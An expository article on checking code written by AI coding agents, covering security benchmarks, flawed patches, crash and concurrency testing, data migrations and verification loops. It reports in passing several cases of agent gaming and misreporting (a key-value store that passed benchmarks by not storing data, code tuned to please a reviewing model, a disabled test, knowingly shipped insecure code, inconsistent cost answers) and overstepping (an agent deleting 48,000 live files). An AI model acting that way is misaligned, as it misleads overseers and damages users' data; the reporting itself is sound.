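The online shop's rule that customers can't see one another's addresses is easy to write down, but no number of successful orders can show that the rule always holds. A feature test only checks that something happens when a customer uses the shop as intended, whereas a rule that something must never happen must hold whatever anybody sends.

A low failure rate in normal use is also poor evidence of security, because attackers choose their inputs. If a program misbehaves on one request in a billion, its users may never notice, but an attacker who works out which request triggers the fault can send it repeatedly.

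### When a single run can't reveal the flaw

Suppose an agent tries to stop strangers from emptying account A by passing the caller's identity to `transfer` and comparing it with the account's owner:

```python
def transfer(caller, source, target, amount):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > read_balance(source):
        return "amount not available"
    if caller != owner(source):
        return "not your account"
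    write_balance(source, read_balance(source) - amount)
    write_balance(target, read_balance(target) + amount)
    return "done"
```

This version stops the theft, as long as the website takes `caller` from its login system and not from the request. But it reveals the balance to strangers. If a stranger asks to move 50 out of account A, the reply is "not your account" when A holds 100 and "amount not available" when A holds 20. By varying the amount, the stranger can work out any balance below 1,000 in ten requests. Checking the owner before the balance fixes this.

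Both replies are true, so a tester who looks at one run sees nothing wrong. Together, though, they break the rule that what a stranger sees must not depend on the balance. Computer scientists call this kind of rule noninterference. Testing it requires sending the same request twice, with a different balance each time, and comparing the replies.

Response times can reveal secrets in the same way. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The code passed the feature's tests, but an outsider could use differences in its response times to learn which usernames exist.

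### Working code and secure code

The Django task comes from SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 features from open-source Python projects. The original code for each feature had a security flaw that somebody later fixed. Zhao and colleagues removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again with a general reminder about security, and ran hidden tests for both the feature and the flaw. The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 61% of the features, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%.

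The figures show that when a task makes a security flaw easy to introduce, passing the feature's tests is very weak evidence that the agent avoided the flaw. The researchers chose only tasks where the programmers' own first versions had failed the security tests, so the figures don't show that agents write less secure code than people, or that five in six of an agent's everyday features have a flaw.

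Newer models do better, but not by as much as their other results might suggest. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* ranks 21 combinations of harness and model on SusVibes. Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits from low scores. It had to lower some scores because agents had found the real fix in leftover files or recalled it from training (Compagna, 2026, *Recall not reasoning*). After the corrections, security scores were still far below the scores for working code. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a 186-task version of SusVibes in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*.

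*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, LSCBench, built from 150 real flaws in seven programming languages. Each flaw is the basis for three tasks, ranging from writing a missing function to writing a whole section of a program, and the requests never mention security.

| Benchmark | Agent | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 61.0% | 10.5% |
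| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| SusVibes, Endor Labs | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| SusVibes, Le and colleagues | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% |
| LSCBench, Wu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 25.1% on LSCBench, the highest of the six models. It avoided a given flaw at all three task sizes only about 12% of the time, so one secure answer doesn't show that a model can reliably recognize the danger.

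The problem may be smaller for new programs than in LSCBench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 sometimes reproduced the original program from memory, including its flaw, which they couldn't do with a program that nobody had written before. Anthropic's safety filters also rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts.

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of flaw. Across the six models, 34% of solutions were working and secure when the danger was a memory error, 18% when it was missing access control, and under 1% when the program could reveal data it should withhold. Wu and colleagues point out that a careful programmer adds a memory check while writing the line of code. A rule about who may see what usually isn't in the code or the request, so the agent has to think about how people will use and attack the finished program.

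### Applications already online

Benchmarks contain deliberate traps, so evidence from software that agents have built for real users is also useful. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) studied web applications whose owners had left at least 90% of the code to agents, mainly Claude Code and the app-building service Lovable. The researchers randomly picked 200 applications from 984 that were online. Agents audited each one four times, and a reported flaw counted only if two of the researchers agreed that it was exploitable.

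They confirmed 1,186 flaws, about two-thirds of them of high or critical severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. The most common kind was faulty access control, which also allowed the theft from account A and affected 64% of the applications. The study has no comparison group of human-written applications, and many of these projects were rushed. In the larger collection the sample came from, the median time from first to last change was about eight days.

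More than half of the flaws (55.5%) broke a rule that the user's request hadn't mentioned. Another 9.3% came from protection that the agent had added in some places but not everywhere it was needed. In one application, the agent added a check on the caller to a new group of functions but left 11 older functions without one. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines could easily approve that change, because the 11 unprotected functions aren't among them.

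### Do models fail to see the flaw or fail to act?

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, May 2026) gave each of seven models 81 short Python tasks. Depending on the model, 73% to 90% of the programs had at least one flaw. The researchers say that models can identify vulnerabilities in code they wrote themselves, and some of the programs contained a comment warning that the code was highly insecure. These findings suggest that models can do better than they do by default.

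The study doesn't support that claim well enough. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for six of the twelve kinds of flaw, including in GPT-4o's own programs, but they didn't measure how many flaws it missed or how many of its reports were wrong. The models, which included Claude 3, are also several generations old.

Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws they studied had arisen, and had agents redo each job three times under each of eight conditions. The table shows six of those conditions.

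| Change from the standard setup | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra, short request) | 25.7% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security instructions | 11.9% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Asking for a review barely changed the rate, but saying that the code was for production cut it by more than half. Detailed instructions made things worse, apparently because the agents followed them literally and used less of their own judgement.

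The flaw returned in 434 runs across all eight conditions. In 90 of them (21%), the agent explicitly recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A harness could keep the agent from finishing until it has resolved every risk it mentions. That rule wouldn't help in the other runs, where the agents left no sign of having noticed the risk.

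Some models write secure code much more often when asked to. Wu and colleagues added one sentence, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, to every LSCBench task. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained 16 to 17 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. Much of the problem for the better models is therefore that they don't write code as securely as they can by default. Even with the reminder, most solutions still failed, and the models got hardly any better at deciding which data to withhold.

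In 2025, Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, but the share of its solutions that were secure stayed at 10.5%, and the share that worked fell from 61% to 56%. The model fixed some flaws but broke features that had worked before.

Training may make models more likely to check for security flaws. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller and less secure model than GPT-5.6 Sol, planned for and tested for the hidden danger less than half as often. They then trained Qwen to do both. On 78 SusVibes tasks with kinds of weakness that were missing from the training data, its share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 7.7% to 19.2%. Training only on examples of secure code was less reliable, and it made results slightly worse on one set of tasks.

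### What each kind of check can establish

A static analyser such as CodeQL searches code for dangerous patterns, such as a visitor's input reaching a database command unchecked. It can examine code that no test reaches, but it has no information about who owns each account, so it would miss a flaw that lets one user steal from another's account. Memory checkers and proofs that a program can't crash give solid evidence about memory errors, but they would miss this flaw too. A model that reads the code might notice that the ownership check is missing, but its answer would only be an unverified judgement.

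The strongest evidence of a flaw is a working demonstration. For the theft, this could be a script that logs in to a test copy of the bank as a stranger and takes 10 from account A. For the leaked balance, the script would make the same request at two different balances and show that the replies differ. If an agent fails to produce a demonstration, the code may be safe, or the agent may not have thought of the right attack.

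Le and colleagues measured several checks on code that three models had written for 119 small tasks with known security dangers.

| Check | Flaws missed | Safe cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 66.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 28.1% | 50.4% |
| Attack, with a detector for crashes and memory errors | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| Attack, with the detector and 21 fixed rules about behaviour | 2.6% | 2.3% |
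| The same, with GPT-5.2 judging unclear cases | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The results in the last three rows would be worse in practice, where a check would also have to invent the attacks. In these tests the researchers supplied them, so the results show only how well a check recognizes an attack that succeeds. The two checks that only read the code may also have flagged real flaws that the benchmark doesn't test for, which would count against them.

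In FALCON, the researchers' full system, a model has to devise the attacks and write them as small scripts that run against the new code. Before judging the results, the system discards any script that attacks a substitute for the real code or performs the forbidden action itself. On SusVibes, this removed about 11% of the scripts. Without this step, an agent could produce false evidence much like the artificial browser that Codex built for Luu.

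Le and colleagues also tested whether each kind of feedback led to better code. Over five rounds of repair on the small tasks, FALCON raised the share of working and secure programs from 61% to 87%. When a model reviewed the code instead, the code scored 16 points higher in that model's reviews but did no better on the hidden tests, so the agent had learned to satisfy the reviewer without making the code safer.

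FALCON's gain was much smaller in large programs, where it raised GPT-5.4's average score on SusVibes from 20% to 25%. Judging whether an attack works is probably no harder in a large program, so the difficulty is likely in finding one among the many possible inputs and paths through the code.

### Patches that leave the flaw in place

Finding a flaw only helps if someone repairs it, and an incomplete repair can be dangerous because people stop looking. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. The developers disclosed all six between March and May 2026, so the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each correct fix involved several files, functions or routes through the code.

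The researchers varied how the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration, and how much correct information the models received. They collected 6,480 patches and excluded 400 because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, nothing else harmed | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but the program's other behaviour changed | 20.1% |
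| Flaw still there, a new one added, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with only correct guidance about the flaw and its remedy, and fell to 15% with wrong guidance about the cause or the remedy. A harness that passes along a reviewing model's mistaken diagnosis could therefore be worse than one that passes along nothing.

Many patches closed only some of the routes to the flaw, and others blocked the example attack without removing the underlying weakness. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes had some fragility of this kind. A comparable patch for `transfer` would refuse requests from the stranger named in the bug report but accept them from every other stranger, and it would still pass a test that replays the original theft.

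*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, reports that the model that wrote each patch graded it in a fresh conversation, and that the other model graded it too. The researchers averaged the two grades for the published figures and sent disagreements to people. Because the same models wrote and graded the patches, the grades may contain some of the same mistakes as the patches.

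The low success rate also reflects how 1Password set up its test. It chose flaws with complicated fixes, used default levels of effort, and spent less than $3 per attempt on average. It acknowledges that these limits may have held the models back. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests both finding and patching security bugs, the best model scored 80% in November and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76%. These scores aren't directly comparable with 1Password's, and 1Password's standard was strict. A clean fix had to close every known route of attack and leave the rest of the program's behaviour intact.

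Anthropic told 1Password that models now produce patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended checking patches by running them instead of just reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

### Attackers have the same models

Models are much better at finding flaws in existing software than these patching results might suggest. Anthropic's models have found thousands of confirmed vulnerabilities in open-source projects, as well as bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Defenders can use this ability before attackers do. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) describes how the company, which makes login software, searched its own code with four sequences of model calls. One sequence has eight steps, each in a fresh Codex or Claude Code session, and goes back up to three times to search code it missed.

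Checking a program before release can help a great deal, even if attackers later use the same model. Suppose a new program has ten flaws, and each pass by the model has a 50% chance of finding any given one. If the developer makes five passes and correctly fixes every flaw found, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the ten remains. After ten passes, the chance is 1%, so an attacker with the same model would usually find nothing, however long they searched.

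But if the program has an eleventh flaw that the model always overlooks, both sides will miss it until a better model arrives, and then they are in a race. The attacker needs only one flaw and a way to use it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a fix that works and get it to every user. 1Password's results show how often such fixes fail. Software already in use starts in this race because nobody checked it with a current model before release.

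Access to a better model gives only a short lead. In May 2026, Schneier noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. A defender who relies on having the best model must therefore quickly search the code again each time a better one appears.

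Knowledge of the program can give developers a longer-lasting advantage over attackers. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude found far more of the 21 logic bugs when given the rule each one broke. A bank's developers can tell their model who may move money from each account, including exceptions for joint owners and company accountants. An attacker can guess that strangers aren't supposed to empty account A, but will usually have to work out the less obvious rules from the outside.

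## Checking for data corruption

Repairing code that corrupts a bank's data prevents new damage, just as repairing code that let strangers empty an account stops the thefts. But balances that are already wrong stay wrong until somebody finds and corrects them.

Suppose the power fails between the two writes of `transfer` on 1 March, so A loses 10 and B gains nothing. The program restarts normally and shows no error. The bank copies the file every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. When B's owner complains on 15 April, every remaining copy contains the mistake. Even if the bank had an older copy, restoring it would erase six weeks of legitimate transfers, so somebody has to work out the right balances from other records. By then the bank may also have refused a payment or calculated interest using the wrong balance.

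### What a crash can leave behind

Database engineers use the abbreviation ACID for four properties that *Anomaly Pattern-guided Transaction Bug Testing in Relational Databases* (2025) calls essential in systems such as banking. For `transfer`, they mean:

- Atomicity: both writes take effect, or neither does.
- Consistency: every transfer leaves the data obeying the bank's rules, such as the ban on negative balances.
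- Isolation: transfers that run at the same time don't interfere with one another.
- Durability: once the program has answered "done", the transfer survives a crash.

Durability is easy to get wrong because operating systems often hold new data in memory before writing it to disk. A program can report success and then lose the transfer in a power failure. To prevent this, the program has to make the operating system write the data to disk, and wait for confirmation before reporting success.

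The table shows where the two-line `transfer` can stop while moving 10 from A, which holds 100, to B, which holds 0. The last column shows the result if an operator sees that the job failed and runs it again.

| Where the program stops | A and B | A and B after running it again |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | 100 and 0 | 90 and 10 |
| Between the writes | 90 and 0 | 80 and 10 |
| After the second write, before reporting success | 90 and 10 | 80 and 20 |

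In the last row the customer has paid twice, but the total is still 100, so a nightly check of the total would miss it.

The program can protect the balances from a crash by first writing each transfer to a log, which is a separate file. It adds a record such as "transfer 7: A becomes 90, B becomes 10, end" and waits until the record is on the disk before it changes the balances. After a crash, it reads the log and carries out any complete record that it hasn't marked as finished, and only then accepts new transfers.

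| Where the program stops | A and B at restart | A and B after reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| While writing the record | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| After the record, before the first balance | 100 and 0 | 90 and 10 |
| Between the two balances | 90 and 0 | 90 and 10 |
| After the second balance | 90 and 10 | 90 and 10 |

The record gives the new balances instead of an instruction to subtract 10, so applying it twice does no harm. If the word "end" is missing, the record is incomplete and the program can ignore it. The transfer number prevents double payment, because the program can skip transfer 7 if it is already in the log.

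PostgreSQL and many other databases keep a log like this, so an agent should normally use a database transaction instead of building its own log. A transaction doesn't detect repeated requests, though, so the program still has to save the transfer number along with the balances.

The log also relies on the disk having done what it reports. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a proof that data survives a crash may assume storage guarantees that the real device doesn't provide.

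### Crashing the program at every write

A tester can cause such crashes deliberately:

1. Run the program normally and note each point where it changes something outside itself, such as a database or a file.
2. Restore the original data, run the program again and kill it just before the first change.
3. Check the data, then repeat the request as an operator would and check the data again.
4. Do the same for every other change.

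An agent can do all of this alone, and a program that makes fifty changes needs only about fifty crashes.

Very few studies have measured how often AI-written code corrupts data. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) say they know of no earlier study that crashed application code written by models, ran it again and examined what was left. They gave ten models 24 everyday tasks, including a money transfer, and tested 9,100 answers.

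The database tasks used SQLite through Python's standard library, which has two modes. In the default mode, the library automatically opens a transaction before the first ordinary write. In autocommit mode, which the web framework Django uses by default, the library saves each write immediately unless the code opens a transaction.

Of the working database programs that never left data half-changed in the default mode, 54% left it half-changed in autocommit mode. For the money transfer, no working program failed in the default mode, but 39% failed in autocommit mode. The programs were identical in both modes, so their apparent safety had come from the library. Some would also have fooled a reviewer because they used `with conn:`, a Python construction that looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode. An agent that ran crash tests only in the default mode would have wrongly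 concluded that its code was safe.

The programs did much worse where the library couldn't help. On tasks that combined a database with something outside it, such as an email that no transaction can take back, 60% of working programs were unsafe even in the default mode. On tasks that used only files, 68% were unsafe. The researchers had told the models that the email service would ignore a repeated message with the same identifier, but many programs didn't include an identifier.

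The request made a large difference. The table shows the share of working database programs that were unsafe in autocommit mode.

| Request | Six local code models | Four general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Describes only the task | 78% | 54% |
| Also says that the connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Also asks for code that survives a crash and is safe to rerun | 52% | 27% |

The general-purpose models were also good at repairing unsafe programs. When Mahmud and colleagues told them what the code had to survive, the models fixed 85% to 98% of the programs in one attempt. Across all ten models, showing them the crash that caused the failure raised the success rate by only about three percentage points. As with security, the better models can often write safe code but don't do so by default.

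These percentages depend on the choice of tasks, and the study didn't compare the models with humans. Each model answered once without tools, so an agent that tests its work may do better. The researchers killed the program but left the computer running. Data that the operating system was holding in memory therefore survived, so these tests couldn't detect durability failures.

### Two transfers at once

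Data can also be corrupted when nothing crashes. Suppose account A holds 100 and accounts B and C are empty. One transfer moves 10 from A to B while another moves 20 from A to C. Both read A's balance as 100. The first then sets it to 90, and the second sets it to 80. B and C receive the full amounts, so the three accounts now hold 110 instead of 100. Engineers call this a lost update, because the second write erases the effect of the first.

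Putting each transfer in a transaction may not prevent lost updates. *TOKI* (2026) tested conflicting updates in PostgreSQL with 2 to 16 simultaneous writers, running each combination of writer count and isolation level 30 times. An update was lost in every run at the database's default isolation level, but in none at two stricter levels, where the database prevented the loss by cancelling the conflicting transaction. A program that uses those levels must be able to retry cancelled transactions.

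A concurrency checker looks for this kind of error in a history, a record of when each request started and finished and what it returned. It searches for an order in which the same requests, run one at a time, would have given the same results. In the example, either order leaves A with 70, so the final balance can be 80 only if the transfers interfered. A stricter checker also requires the order to respect real time, so a transfer that finished before another began must come first.

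Ten transfers have 3,628,800 possible orders, so checkers need shortcuts or short histories. According to *Reasoning about Transactional Isolation Levels with Isolde* (2026), five transactions, which have only 120 possible orders, are usually enough to produce an example of an isolation error.

The checker can only find collisions that happen during the test. Deterministic simulation produces collisions by running the program with a simulated clock, network and disk. A random number generator determines anything that could vary, such as which transfer runs next, how late a message arrives or whether the power fails. The generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting number, called the seed, so running the test again with that seed repeats the collision.

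If seed 4127 causes a lost update, running seed 4127 again repeats every delay and failure. An agent can then add diagnostic messages and watch the bug happen. Once the code changes, the same seed may produce different events, so the agent should test its repair on many seeds.

This method suits bugs like the one SQLite's developers couldn't reproduce in normal use. Antithesis sells the method as a service that explores thousands of paths through a customer's software, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Software Verification in the Age of Coding Agents* (2026), a podcast episode that Antithesis sponsored.

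Exact replay requires control over everything that could vary. Some programs in the crash study used the clock to generate identifiers that were meant to be unique, so a second run looked safe if it happened within the same second but unsafe if it happened a second later. Mahmud and colleagues therefore simulated the time and held several other sources of variation constant. When they repeated the whole study, all 202,401 test outcomes were the same. But a simulation includes only the failures its author thought of, so a real disk may still fail in some other way.

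### Rules that somebody has to supply

An agent can trigger crashes, run seeds and check histories by itself, but it needs a way to tell which results are acceptable. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested how models handle rules that a database doesn't enforce. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to write commands that changed a university's data. One of the six rules limited each instructor to five advisees.

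When the request didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers checked any of them. When it listed all six, the results were still poor:

| What the command did | Answers out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Checked the rule, but changed nothing and gave no error if the change would break it | 40 |
| Checked the rule and gave an error | 15 |
| Checked nothing | 4 |
| The answer was empty | 1 |

A program that runs one of the 40 silent commands could easily continue as if the change had succeeded. Checks that give an error can also fail if two requests arrive together, because each may count four students and then add a fifth. Only one of the 60 answers used PostgreSQL's general solution, which is its strictest isolation level with retries. The researchers identified these timing problems by reading the commands, without running them concurrently.

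Kalumin and Deshpande conclude that the rules belong in the database, where they apply to every program and agent that writes to it. Most databases can enforce a rule that concerns one row at a time, such as "no balance below zero", but they usually can't enforce a limit that involves several rows, such as the number of students per instructor. The researchers built a PostgreSQL extension for some rules of this second kind. An agent could install such checks, but someone who knows the organization has to supply or confirm the rules.

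Even the most basic rule can be missing. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a key-value store (a simple database that saves each value under a name) about six times faster by no longer storing the data. The original experiment is in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), where agents built stores to run as fast as possible on a standard benchmark. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped, and a surprised reviewer read the code.

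The benchmark calculated each value from its name and a 16-byte seed. The agent's program saved only the seed and recalculated the value on request. Everything then fitted in memory and every answer was correct, so the program passed its tests. Real customers' data can't be recalculated from a seed, so the store would have been useless for it.

Liu and colleagues recommend test values that contain hidden randomness, along with tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure. The hidden randomness is probably the most important part, because a store that had saved its seeds could recalculate every predictable value after a restart. Another agent in their system periodically reads the code for such tricks and adds tests to catch them. Krentsel and colleagues, some of whom ran the original experiment, admit that they hadn't thought to write down that a store must keep the values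 its users give it.

The finished stores were faster than the best established alternative on all 18 specifications and passed five crash tests. But the crash rule allowed a store to lose recent writes, as long as it never kept a later write after losing an earlier one from the same sequence of requests. That may be acceptable for a web page's view counter, but a bank would need a much stricter rule. An agent can test either rule, but the store's owner has to decide how much data it may lose in a crash.

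Developers can also get some of the speed without trusting an agent to build the whole database. *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components* (2026) proposes keeping an existing database and putting agent-written parts behind a boundary that limits the harm they can do. One such part estimates how many rows a query will return. A bad estimate normally slows the query without changing its answer.

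### Getting the original back

For some programs, almost the only rule is that a round trip must return the original data. The compression program lean-zip has a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, whatever the file contains. Agents repeatedly changed the program to make it faster, and the proof had to pass after each change. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) cites a benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust program. Some other compression libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

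The key-value store's trick wouldn't work here, because the proof covers every possible file, not just a benchmark's predictable data. But a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged would satisfy the round-trip rule, so somebody also has to check that the files get smaller.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much models damage files they edit directly. Nineteen models edited documents from 52 fields and then reversed each edit. For example, a model might split a financial ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one. After ten of these round trips, software compared the result with the original.

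The best three models lost about 25% of the content on average over the 20 edits. If the damage were evenly spread, that would be about 1.4% per edit, which a user could easily overlook. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Giving four models basic tools to read and write files and run code made their average results slightly worse.

All 19 models are older than today's best, and their tools were simpler than those in a modern coding agent. The result is still a good reason to have an agent write a program to convert important data, where possible, instead of retyping the data. Another person or agent can test the program on known examples, and the original data stays available for comparison.

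### Moving millions of rows

A migration, which moves data from one database to another, can damage every record at once. Counting the rows on both sides catches missing records but not changed ones. If the records hold account balances, comparing the totals catches a single wrong balance but not two balances that were swapped. A checksum is a short number calculated from the data. Almost any change to the data changes the checksum, so comparing checksums catches more errors than comparing counts or totals. A test harness can compare checksums for blocks of rows, such as a thousand at a time, then check individual rows wherever two blocks differ.

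Two databases may store the same date differently, so the checking program needs to convert both versions to a common form before comparing them. If it reuses the agent's conversion code, a mistake in that code can make a faulty copy look correct. A matching copy may also contain errors that were already in the old database, so the program should also check rules such as "no balance below zero".

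The migration tool from Cockroach Labs, a database company, compares rows in a separate step after loading them. *Five months treating bugs like patients* (Storm and Shamim, 2026) describes how agents added support for IBM's Db2 database, including this step, in under two days. The company reports only seven reverts in five months of agent work on more than a million lines of code, but revert counts are weak evidence about errors that nobody has noticed.

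A larger test took place in November, when agents moved 24 million rows from an 87 GB SQLite file to PostgreSQL. The data belonged to Agent Swarm, an open-source system for running teams of coding agents, and *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (Agent Swarm, 2026) is the team's log of the move. Two developers required Agent Swarm to keep working with both databases and to pass every end-to-end test on each. One developer also listed 18 decisions and the conditions under which the agents should stop.

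Agents wrote the PostgreSQL version over a weekend. They copied the data three times, first from a restored copy of the live database, then in a rehearsal on the new server, and finally for the actual migration. Their copying tool reported each row that PostgreSQL rejected, so no rejected row could be lost unnoticed. The live system switched over at 01:44 on 26 November and produced its first error at 01:46. The team also found a script that the agents had missed.

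The speed is impressive, and rehearsing on real data was sensible. But the only account comes from the team that did the work, and they published it on the day of the switch. Some kinds of corruption take weeks to appear, so the team couldn't have ruled them out by then.

### When the agent itself does the damage

An agent can also destroy data while it works, even if the code it writes is correct. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing links to folders elsewhere on the computer. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stored the history of the files, so the owner couldn't recover them from there.

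Crash tests and proofs of the finished software wouldn't have prevented this. The harness has to limit what the agent can delete, as Replit did when it separated development databases from live ones. The owner also needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

Agents can also corrupt records by repeating an action, such as charging a customer's card again after getting no reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents on such actions with deliberately introduced faults. When every action accepted an identifying key, which works like the transfer number in the log, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Automatic retries that the agent couldn't see cut the share of actions completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

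## Running the checks continuously, and how reliable they must be

No single check catches all three bugs in `transfer`, and the useful checks take very different amounts of time. An overdraft test runs in milliseconds, a search for attacks may take hours, and some mistakes go unnoticed until a customer complains. The designers of a harness therefore have to choose which checks must finish before a change goes ahead and which can run afterwards.

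### A full loop

Suppose a bank's agents change the transfer program all day. Their harness could work like this:

1. At each edit, the harness compiles the code and runs quick tests, including an attempted overdraft. This takes seconds, and the agent gets the results while it is still working.
2. Before a merge, the harness runs slower tests for perhaps ten minutes. It kills the program at each write, attempts a transfer as a stranger, and has a model review the change in a fresh conversation.
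3. In the background, other machines fuzz the latest shared version day and night, and agents try to prove rules such as "no balance falls below zero".
4. At release, 1% of customers get the new version. If errors increase or balances don't add up, the harness switches those customers back. Otherwise it moves on to 10% of customers and then to everyone.
5. In use, a nightly job checks the balances and an agent reads customers' complaints. For each confirmed bug, an agent writes a test that fails on the faulty code, and the harness runs that test on every later change.

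Fuzzing can run indefinitely and a proof attempt may never succeed, so merges can't wait for either. By the time one of them exposes a bug, agents may have built dozens of changes on top of the faulty code. At Cockroach Labs, Storm and Shamim have an agent that can halt all the other agents' work if the main version of the code breaks. In a staged release, switching customers back to the old code doesn't undo errors in their balances, so the bank also needs records it can use to correct them.

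The last step works best when the new test covers more than the reported case. If a customer paid twice after a retry, an agent could change the fuzzer to retry requests at random, which might expose the same mistake elsewhere. Luu has had models read a project's whole history of bug fixes and related support tickets, then extend a fuzzer until it could find the old bugs without a special case for each. He thinks this helped but can't say by how much.

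### Three companies' loops

Spotify uses agents to change thousands of software components, and its harness chooses which checks to run based on the files in each component. If it finds `pom.xml`, for example, it runs the build and tests for Maven, a Java build tool. The agent can request verification, but the harness doesn't show it which checks will run and returns only the relevant error messages. A model then judges the finished change, and its most common reason for a veto is that the agent went beyond the request, such as by disabling an unreliable test. Those vetoes are valuable because a disabled test can't catch errors in later changes.

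Boris Cherny of Anthropic wants production code written by Claude to meet a higher standard than code written by people. Willison (2026) quotes his list of guardrails, which includes many tests and style rules, end-to-end tests run by Claude, daily fuzzing, automated code and security reviews, and automated refactoring. Cherny warns that without them the code can become hard to maintain. The list covers much of the loop above but doesn't include figures for how many bugs each guardrail catches.

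At Cockroach Labs, some agents plan the work and others review the plan before coding starts. Another agent checks for stuck tasks every thirty minutes. When the agents added support for the Db2 database, they split the job into 32 smaller issues and merged 27 pull requests. Reviewing agents sent work back 55 times, or about twice per merged pull request, and only two issues needed a human. The models cost $4,172. Similar work for Oracle's database in 2024 had taken nine months and about $160,000 of engineers' time.

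Storm and Shamim would accept agents that took ten times as long if that kept wrong data out of a customer's database. The agents' record of seven reverts in five months, over more than a million lines of code, is encouraging, but if a migration tool silently altered a few rows, its code might not be reverted for months.

### Why the loop needs outside feedback

Luu hasn't managed to build a loop that keeps improving quality without outside feedback. He finds that a loop left alone for a few days or a week usually still does some useful work, but much less than when he checks it daily. In spring 2026 he had agents play several well-known programmers and some contrarians, who met repeatedly to correct the loop's direction. The agent playing Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, resisted needless complexity, and the one playing Luu insisted on measuring things before building them. The loop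 then needed less of Luu's attention, but still some.

This is one engineer's experience, and newer models may do better. But there is reason to expect the problem to last, because rerunning the same tests won't reveal a missing rule, such as the ban on strangers moving money. An agent might think of the rule, but otherwise it has to come from someone who knows the bank or from a customer who has lost money.

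Cuadron and Gupta found that a little outside information helps agents repair requests they missed. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of these when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test.

At Luu's company, agents turn support tickets into proposed fixes and try to add tests that would have found each bug. People review the fixes and so far know of no false positives. But tickets arrive late, and few affected users file them. Luu matched major incidents with support tickets and found that a typical incident affected about 200 users for every ticket. He guesses that the ratio is above 10,000 to one for many subtle bugs. He therefore prefers to release changes to a fraction of users first and have agents watch error logs and other measurements as well as tickets.

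### When to stop, and who pays

For a single change, the harness can stop when every required check passes. It also needs a limit on attempts or spending, after which it hands the problem to a person. Dennis Snell, the developer who had complained about worthless bug reports, left Codex working on what he expected to be a small task. When he asked after a few days what it had cost, Codex answered $60 million, then $200,000 when he asked again.

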